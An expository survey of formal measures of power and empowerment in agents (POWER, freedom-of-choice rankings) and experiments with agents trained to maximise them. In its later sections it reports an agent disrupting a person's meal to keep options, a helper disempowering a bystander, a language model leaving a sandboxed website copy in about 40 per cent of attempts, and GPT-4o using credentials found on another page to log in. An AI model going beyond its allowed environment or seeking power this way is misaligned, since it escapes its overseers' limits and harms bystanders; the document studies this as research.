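The free light records one fact, but a state could also record everything the agent has done. A forum commenter, ofer, raised this objection to POWER, and Turner quotes the argument in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. Suppose a student writes about every action they take in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. No two courses of action then lead to the same state, so the map of possible moves becomes a tree that keeps branching.

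If b actions are available at every step, then every state has b new states one step ahead, b² two steps ahead, and so on. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, POWER is therefore the same in every state. In the house with the trapdoor, falling into the pit would not reduce a blogger's POWER, provided they could still choose among b things to write about there. The other measures also fail to distinguish between states, since empowerment over n steps is n · log₂ b in all of them and the undiscounted count is always infinite.

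What the record contains matters. If it lists only the places a person has been, someone in the pit still has just one possible future, while someone in the hall has many. POWER becomes equal everywhere only if the record lists the actions themselves, even those with no other effect. (The scores are exactly equal only if the record can grow forever, which takes the example outside the finite environments that Turner and colleagues' theorems cover.)

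Turner replies that a modeller is not free to describe the states in any way they like. A real-world agent receives observations and sends actions in particular formats, and once these are fixed, the environment determines the MDP. Turner's example, which also appears in a version of the post called *MDPs are not subjective*, is the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game. If the "game over" screen were really 5 googolplex different states, most reward functions would favour dying at once, because dying would offer so many choices. But the agent's observations don't distinguish that many screens, which is a fact rather than a modelling choice.

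In the comments, ofer gives the example of a chatbot that sells things. Its state is all the text so far, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser. Turner agrees that POWER is then constant and sees no problem with that. Nothing in the conversation can expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to produce text. How states are represented also determines which reward functions anyone can express, and Turner thinks the theory should reflect that.

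Another commenter answers that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the interface. A Pac-Man agent could have just three states: the start, the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would no longer lead to more options. The commenter expects the choice to matter little in practice, because an agent needs more than three states to play well, and a usable model can't record everything.

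Turner's reply is convincing when the question is what a particular trained agent will tend to do, since that agent's observations have a definite format. It helps much less with measuring how much a person can do, because nobody has specified a format for a person's observations. It also doesn't settle which recorded differences an agent's goals will be about. If the modeller keeps the original model's reward functions, which ignore the blog, every state has its original POWER. This fits ofer's conclusion that POWER needs a well-chosen reward distribution.

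### Two cars that differ only in colour

Economists found a similar problem with Pattanaik and Xu's theorem that only ranking menus by their number of options satisfies their three axioms. Consider menus of ways to travel. A menu with only a train ties with a menu with only a blue car, because neither offers a choice. By the independence axiom, they still tie after we add a red car to each. But someone with a train and a red car seems to have more choice than someone with two cars that differ only in colour.

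Dropping independence is not enough to fix this. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) points out that, under counting, a red car also gives strictly more freedom to someone who already has a blue one, and that this follows from strict monotonicity alone.

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a ranking based on similarity in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000). The modeller judges which options are similar without consulting anyone's preferences. A simple rule of this kind sorts the options into the fewest possible groups of similar options and counts the groups. Applied to reachable states, it would put "kitchen, light on" and "kitchen, light off" in one group, and the hall's count would go back to four.

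Similar options are hard to group because small differences can add up to a large one. Each stone in a row of 100 paving stones is much like the next, but the two ends may be in different neighbourhoods. The row makes 50 groups if only adjacent stones count as similar, and 10 if stones up to ten apart do. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the ranking may depend on it.

Other rankings depend on how far apart the options are. Klemisch-Ahlert compares the ranges that menus span and works out what to do when range and number conflict. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Gravel and Bervoets, 2004) characterises a rule that compares only the most dissimilar pair on each menu, and a refinement that breaks ties. If differences in place are bigger than any difference in lighting, this rule ranks two distant rooms above a cell with ten light switches. Without the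 refinement, a person who can reach only the two ends of a town ties with one who can also reach everything in between.

### Options that someone might want

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential to a menu if removing it would leave less freedom. On one interpretation, an option is essential if it is the best one on the menu according to at least one preference ordering that a reasonable person might have. To compare two menus, they put all the options together, find the essential ones, and count how many each menu contributes. This gives Pattanaik and Xu's count if every option is always essential, while if only one option ever is, the menu with the best option ranks higher.

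For reachable states, this would mean counting only the states that some reasonable reward function makes best. The prisoner's 1,024 light patterns would not be counted if the comparison included somewhere that everyone prefers to the cell. Turner and colleagues similarly exclude any behaviour that no reward function makes uniquely best, but they allow all reward functions, so a light pattern is never excluded.

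The rule has two drawbacks for this purpose. It ignores how similar options are, and it handles exact duplicates awkwardly. If two cars are identical, removing either one is no loss, but removing both is. Puppe and Xu require every menu to have at least one essential option, so the rule has to count one of the two cars and not the other.

The other drawback is that the rule can be circular. Suppose that anyone who would take a slow train would rather take a fast one, and that no other option makes any of the rest pointless.

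- Three slow trains beat a bus and a ferry, by three essential options to two.
- The bus and the ferry beat the fast train, by two to one.
- The fast train beats the three slow trains, by one to none.

Puppe and Xu prove that the ranking avoids such circles only when a single ordering determines which options are essential. In general, then, an option's contribution depends on what else is being compared, and a state has no score of its own to use in an average or a reward.

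POWER can allow for similarity and still give each state a score, because a reward prior can make the rewards of similar states correlated. Suppose two options have normally distributed rewards with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The better of the two is worth, on average,

√((1 − ρ)/π)

Adding a train to a car adds 0.564 in value if their rewards are unrelated. Adding a second car whose reward has a correlation of 0.99 with the first car's adds 0.056, a tenth as much, and if the correlation is 1 it adds nothing. The modeller has to supply the correlations, but they describe what people want, and the modeller can at least collect evidence about that. It is harder to see what evidence would show that a lamp being on or off makes two states.

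### Continuous spaces

In a continuous space the modeller can always draw finer distinctions, so there is no finest description to use as a default. If movement is at all random, the chance of reaching one exact point is usually zero, and so is the value of having that point as a goal. The modeller therefore has to count reachable regions or measure the reachable volume instead of counting states.

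If we count options as regions a person can reach, the size we choose for the regions can change who has more options. Suppose one person can ride a trolley along a 100-metre rail, and another can walk anywhere in a room 5 metres square. With regions 1 metre across, the rider can reach 100 and the walker 25. With regions 10 centimetres across, the rider can reach 1,000 and the walker 2,500. The ranking reverses at 25 centimetres, because halving the width of the regions doubles the number on the rail but quadruples the number in the room.

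Measuring options by volume avoids choosing a region size, but the rail then has zero area and counts for nothing compared with any room. Economists have used volume to compare what people can afford. With income m and two goods at prices p₁ and p₂, the affordable combinations form a triangle with area m²/(2p₁p₂). Halving either price doubles the area, so halving the price of caviar counts as much as halving the price of bread. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) makes this kind of objection to a volume-based ranking that Xu proposed in 2004, whose symmetry axiom treats every dimension as equally important.

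Volume also depends on the scale of measurement. A driver who can choose any speed from 0 to 50 kilometres an hour has as wide a range as one who can choose from 50 to 100. But the second range is three times as wide when measured by kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed.

Ji and colleagues choose a reward prior that partly solves the problem of splitting. They give each state a baseline share and set the variance of its reward to one divided by that share. If a state is split into two equal halves, each half's reward has twice the variance of the original state's reward. An agent that divides its time equally between the halves then gets the same distribution of returns as it did before the split. If every reward had a variance of 1 instead, the split would halve the variance of the returns.

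But this works only if the agent can't choose between the halves. Suppose γ is near 1, all states have equal baseline shares, and someone is locked out of the flat. They can reach only the street, so their average best return is 0. If they can control the light by phone, they can pick the better of two states, each with a reward variance of 8, and their average best return rises to 1.6. The prior corrects for detail that the agent can't control, but a light that the agent can switch at will is still a problem.

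### Unlimited information with nothing to gain

Empowerment has a more serious problem in continuous spaces. Ji and colleagues consider an agent that can go to any of K points inside a ball of radius ε and stay there. Its potential empowerment is γ · log₂ K, however small the ball. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the returns from choosing any two of the points differ by at most 2γε, because the points are at most 2ε apart.

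At γ = 0.9, a person who can put a cup down on any of 1,024 marks inside a circle with a radius of 1 centimetre has 9 bits of potential empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, choosing the best mark instead of the worst gains them at most 0.018. If they can put the cup anywhere in the circle, their potential empowerment is infinite, but the gain is still at most 0.018. Shrinking the circle brings the gain as close to zero as one likes.

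This doesn't contradict Ji and colleagues' lower bound on average reward, because independent rewards allow two marks a millimetre apart to have completely different values, while smooth rewards don't. Assuming that an observer sees the cup's position only to the nearest few centimetres would keep empowerment finite, but one would again have to choose a region size.

In finite environments, too, more information may not bring more reward if the reward prior gives some differences more weight than others, as with the rooms that always give the same reward. Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of distinguishable behaviours and any fixed total variance in the rewards, if all of that variance comes from differences that the agent's choices don't affect.

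An agent that seeks empowerment can also choose badly under less extreme priors. The earlier example compared two rooms that a person always reaches with three rooms where they hit their target 23 times in 30. Suppose rewards vary only among the three rooms and are the same everywhere else. Empowerment is still higher for the pair, so an agent that maximises it goes to the two rooms, where its choice makes no difference to the reward.

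A designer can restrict empowerment to chosen variables, as some do in training. On the toggle board, measuring only the person's location gives 0 bits when the switches work and 3.70 bits when the doors work, which ranks the two cases correctly. But the designer has to know beforehand that the person cares about the rooms and not the lights.

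## What agents do when they maximise these measures

On the toggle board, an assistant that maximised empowerment would lock the person out of every room they wanted. That result was calculated, but several groups have trained agents to maximise these measures or close substitutes. Their experiments help to show whether a high score goes with being able to do more, and what agents do to get a high score.

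### Keeping every goal within reach

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues added the averaged goal-reaching value to the reward of agents that already had a task, such as collecting a coin. The exact calculation ran out of memory in their largest gridworld, so they also trained one small neural network to estimate the values for all goals at once.

One half of the network turns the agent's state into a list of five numbers, and the other half does the same for the goal. Multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding the products and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1 gives the estimated value. Each move the agent makes can be used to train the network on many goals. If the agent moves from state x to state y, the value of that move for any goal further on should be γ times the best value available from y. After each move, the program picks ten goals at random from a stock of 100 states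 the agent has met and adjusts the network's estimates for those goals. It then approximates the average from a sample of ten possible goals.

An agent that maximises the plain average has a reason to interfere with other people. Suppose a person is about to eat some food, and the only two states are "food uneaten" and "food eaten". While the food is uneaten, the agent can reach both states, and at γ = 0.9 the average is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Once the person has eaten it, the average is 0.5. The agent can keep its score up by stopping the meal. If the goals aren't equally likely, stopping the meal still gives a higher score whenever "uneaten" is more than a tenth as likely to be the next goal as "eaten", because the only drawback is a one-step delay in reaching "eaten".

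Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld version of a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, and the shortest path there doesn't touch the dish. Other gridworlds tested whether the agent would break a vase, push a box into a corner, or get boxes stuck while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of such events per episode.

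| Added to the task reward | Dish taken off the belt | Vase broken | Box stuck in corner | Boxes stuck, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain average, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain average, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

In tasks that required an irreversible step, rewarding the agent with the plain average prevented damage that a reward for reversibility did not. But the agent with the exact average took the dish in every episode. The agent with the learned average took it less often, probably because its estimates were less accurate. Rewarding only goals that would also have been reachable if the agent had done nothing cut the rate of taking the dish to 0 with exact values and 0.05 with learned ones.

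The agent spares the vase and takes the food because both actions keep states within reach. The average doesn't depend on whether the agent or somebody else was about to make those states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues expect an agent that maximises empowerment to interfere in the same way.

### Where an agent would go for POWER

An agent that maximised POWER would head for the states with the highest POWER, so a map of POWER over a maze shows where it would go. Suppose the agent can step to any adjacent open cell or stay put, and each cell's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, and POWER is the expected maximum of the rewards within one step, which is 4/5 at a junction of three passages, 3/4 in a corridor and 2/3 at a dead end. At γ = 0.01, all junctions of three passages therefore have about the same POWER,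 wherever they are in the maze.

At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest at a few cells near the middle. A junction within seven steps of every other cell now ranks above one that is ten steps from the furthest cell, although both have the same number of exits. Tsakas found the same shift in decay centrality.

By Turner's bound, neighbouring cells here differ in POWER by at most 0.01 if the agent can undo every step, so a patient agent in a maze without one-way doors has little to gain from seeking POWER. A coloured map can exaggerate these differences. If its colours run from the lowest cell to the highest, such a small difference can look as large as the one between a junction and a dead end at γ = 0.01.

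### Enlarging someone else's options

An agent can also try to increase the options of others. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to do this for another agent, the leader, without telling the helper what the leader's goals were. They measured the leader's options in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps.
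- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps. It is at most the logarithm of the discrete choice, and equals it when all those states are equally likely.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is the same as entropic choice over one step if every action leads to a different state.

These measures are based on the leader's own policy, which is partly random, rather than the best policy for each goal. Discrete choice and entropic choice also count random outcomes as choice. A leader whose room depends on a four-way spinner has a discrete choice of 4 and an entropic choice of 2 bits, but an empowerment of 0. Immediate choice leaves out that kind of luck, but it is low for a leader that strongly prefers one move, even if it could make many others.

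In each experiment, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the leader first, then fixed its policy and trained the helper. In one gridworld, the leader could reach an apple only through a door that stayed open while the helper stood on a switch. The helper went to the switch and stayed there when the horizon was long and the discount factor was high, but did nothing useful when both were low. A helper trained on the leader's reward always got the leader to the apple.

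In a second gridworld, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow hallway. The leader needed no help, but a helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance. Cells in the hallway have few neighbours, so the leader's score drops as soon as it enters the hallway. With a longer horizon, the hallway cells count among the places the leader could reach, so blocking the entrance lowers the leader's score, and the helper stayed out of the way.

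Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried an earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, which trains the helper on an approximation to empowerment. Of the three horizons they tried, the helper opened the door only at three steps, and at that horizon it also blocked the hallway, so none worked in both gridworlds.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained helpers to maximise the leader's immediate choice in two harder games. In the first, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In the second, three helpers protected the leader from pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than when the helpers were trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that these helpers did better because immediate choice gives them a signal at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when the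 leader is caught.

These results are impressive, but the helpers did get some information about the leader's reward, even though they never saw it. The program calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, which had been trained to collect apples or to escape. For example, a leader trained to collect apples has several good moves when it is near several apples, so its next action is less predictable. A helper that makes the leader's actions less predictable may therefore be leading it to apples.

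### Bystanders and programmers

Helping one person can reduce another's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put three agents in randomly generated gridworlds: a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which reappears elsewhere once reached. The assistant is rewarded for the user's effective empowerment, which is how much information the user's actual behaviour carries about later states. The assistant may move a box out of the user's path and into the bystander's.

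Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its value under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Empowerment was lower with the actual assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the gridworlds, depending on that assistant's objective and abilities. These percentages count losses of any size, so they measure how common the harm is but not how serious. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm, and changing the assistant's objective changed the rate a great deal even on the same layouts.

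Like the agent that takes the sushi, this assistant harms someone because its reward doesn't account for them. But the correction that stopped the sushi agent's kind of harm might miss some of the harm this assistant does. As Yang and colleagues point out, a bystander may still be able to end up in any of the same places but have less control over which one, and a measure of reachable states would then show no loss.

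Assistants of this kind can also work with text. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to suggest code to programmers. They started from programs that people had written and used a second language model to judge how predictable each continuation was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, then stop. The idea is that a person typing predictable code has little influence over what comes next, so the assistant should write that part and hand over to the programmer when there is a real decision to make.

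In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent less of what they had accepted. When another language model played the programmer, its success rate on hard problems was on average 192 per cent higher with this assistant than with one trained by ordinary fine-tuning. The results support stopping at points of uncertainty, but they are only indirect evidence about empowerment, because Ellis and colleagues never calculate how many outcomes a programmer can bring about. Unpredictable code may reflect an arbitrary choice of variable name as easily as an important decision.

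### Seeking empowerment in a survival game

Until recently, agents maximised their own empowerment mostly in small or simple environments, because finding the best mix of behaviours from every state is too slow in large ones. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that uses one policy to learn skills and another to look for states where those skills work well.

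At the start of a skill, the program draws a random label z, and the skill policy acts on it. A classifier then looks at the starting state s and a later state s₊ and tries to work out which label the policy had. If p(z) is the probability of the label before looking and q(z | s, s₊) is the probability the classifier gives it afterwards, the estimate of empowerment is the average of

log₂ [q(z | s, s₊) / p(z)]

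With eight equally likely skills and a classifier that is always right, the estimate would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An imperfect classifier extracts less information than the later state contains, so on average the estimate is never more than the skills' effective empowerment, which is never more than the potential empowerment of s. The skill policy gets a higher reward when the classifier can identify its label, so it learns skills with different results. The second policy takes the estimate as its reward and moves to states where the estimate is high. In each episode, the second policy acts first, and then a random skill takes over from the state it reached.

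Ji and colleagues tested the method in a fast version of Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights zombies and skeletons. Both policies could see everything a player normally would, but the classifier could see only the player's inventory. Otherwise the agent might have learned skills for controlling its own health or hunger, including one for losing health.

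The agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode without any reward for them. The best earlier method that explored without a task reward unlocked about 5.5 after the same amount of training. In one episode, the second policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills made a pickaxe, mined stone, built a furnace, planted a sapling or killed an enemy.

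Agents also surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, and learned to dodge or kill attackers. A dead player can't influence its inventory, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to stay alive. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make more complex tools. The evidence for shelters is weaker than the evidence for achievements, because Ji and colleagues show only selected episodes and don't report how often the agents built shelters.

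The restriction to inventory probably explains part of the success. Many of the 22 achievements involve collecting materials or making tools, so an agent that seeks control over its inventory is already working towards them. As with the toggle board, the designers chose which differences should count.

Ji and colleagues compared their method with two earlier methods of maximising empowerment in simulated physical environments, one with a four-legged robot and a football in an arena, and one with a gripper and blocks. With the new method, the robot went to the middle of the arena when the classifier's input included everything there, and to the ball when the input was only the ball's position. The gripper went to the blocks and stayed by them. Under the earlier methods, the robot often barely moved, and the gripper knocked the blocks but didn't stay near them. Ji and colleagues didn't run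 earlier empowerment methods in Crafter.

Some of their other tests show that a higher estimate doesn't always mean more control. When a more flexible classifier took everything in the arena as input, the estimate rose, but the robot's skills moved it less far. Such a classifier can learn to tell skills apart by tiny differences. To discourage this, the standard method in these environments adds noise to the classifier's input, which in effect sets a minimum size for differences that count. In Crafter, leaving out one part of the skill reward raised the number of achievements above nine, but the method then no longer estimated empowerment.

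### High scores and success at tasks

If empowerment measures how prepared an agent is, training an agent to seek it should make later goals easier to learn. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested this in a gridworld in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. They trained agents to maximise empowerment, then trained the same agents to reach particular squares. For each of the simpler learning algorithms, they did 835 runs, covering every possible goal.

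The simpler algorithms learned faster after this preparation than from scratch. DQN, which learns the value of each action, also did better in the end, but PPO, a more advanced algorithm, showed no clear gain. The horizon again mattered, because over 32 steps an agent could reach nearly every square from nearly anywhere, so the scores barely varied and gave it little to learn from. Schneider and colleagues got the best results from a discounted sum of empowerment over many horizons. However, calculating the prepared agents' first reward required a full map of the grid, which gave them an advantage, separate from the measure itself, over the agents that started from scratch.

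Empowerment might also show how capable an agent is without anyone writing tests. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated the effective empowerment of language models that browse websites and use software tools. They trained a network to judge how well the current page predicts a later one, first without the model's action and then with it. The improvement shows how much information the action carries about the later page. In two small puzzles where they could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates ranked states similarly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

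They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, estimated empowerment correlated strongly with discounted task reward (0.83 to 0.94). On the shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. If the combinations were independent, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven.

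The results for three of the models on the copy of Reddit show how much depends on the definition of success.

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

OpenAI's o3 completed the most tasks, but it took more steps, which lowered its discounted reward. It completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o mini, though the two had about the same empowerment. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the copy and went to outside websites in about 40 per cent of its attempts. This raised its empowerment but did not help it complete tasks.

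Song and colleagues found a similar problem in a test of customer service. On airline tasks, larger versions of Qwen2.5 had higher empowerment and higher reward. On retail tasks, where every version failed at least 93 per cent of the time, the smaller versions had higher empowerment because they made up many invalid commands, each of which returned a different error message. The measure was correct in that the commands did influence what the models saw next, but this influence did not help customers.

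### Agents trained on other rewards

Rewarding an agent for having options can make it gather materials, protect itself and keep goals within reach. This doesn't show whether agents trained on other rewards come to value options for their own sake, and neither does a rising score on these measures.

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) asked adults and children to play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without telling them the aim of the game or showing them a score. People with higher empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. Empowerment rose steadily in artificial agents rewarded for novelty or for progress in the game. None of these agents was rewarded for empowerment, so their increase was a by-product of learning to play.

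Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment using only the results of actions that a player had already tried, treated untried actions as giving no control, and added up the scores of all the states. A player who tries more actions in more states will therefore usually get a higher total, whatever their reason for trying them.

Song and colleagues describe a case that looks more like seeking power. They changed a shop's administration site so that the models were no longer logged in automatically. GPT-4o, when it could remember its previous step, found a username and password on another page and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid details and about −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment is never negative, but the estimate can be. A monitor could use such jumps to flag important actions without a list of what to look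 for.

But GPT-4o had been given administrative tasks that it couldn't do without logging in, so logging in would also make sense for a model that was only trying to complete them. Song and colleagues accept that an agent with high empowerment isn't necessarily seeking power. Theory doesn't establish that it is, either, because moving towards higher POWER isn't optimal for some agents.

A better test would offer an agent extra options that its task doesn't require, as the sushi restaurant gridworld does. Taking the dish off the belt would have kept more states within reach, but the agents that Krakovna and colleagues trained on the task alone left it there and went straight to the goal. The detour would have delayed their reward, so the result shows only that these agents wouldn't accept a delay for options they had no use for.
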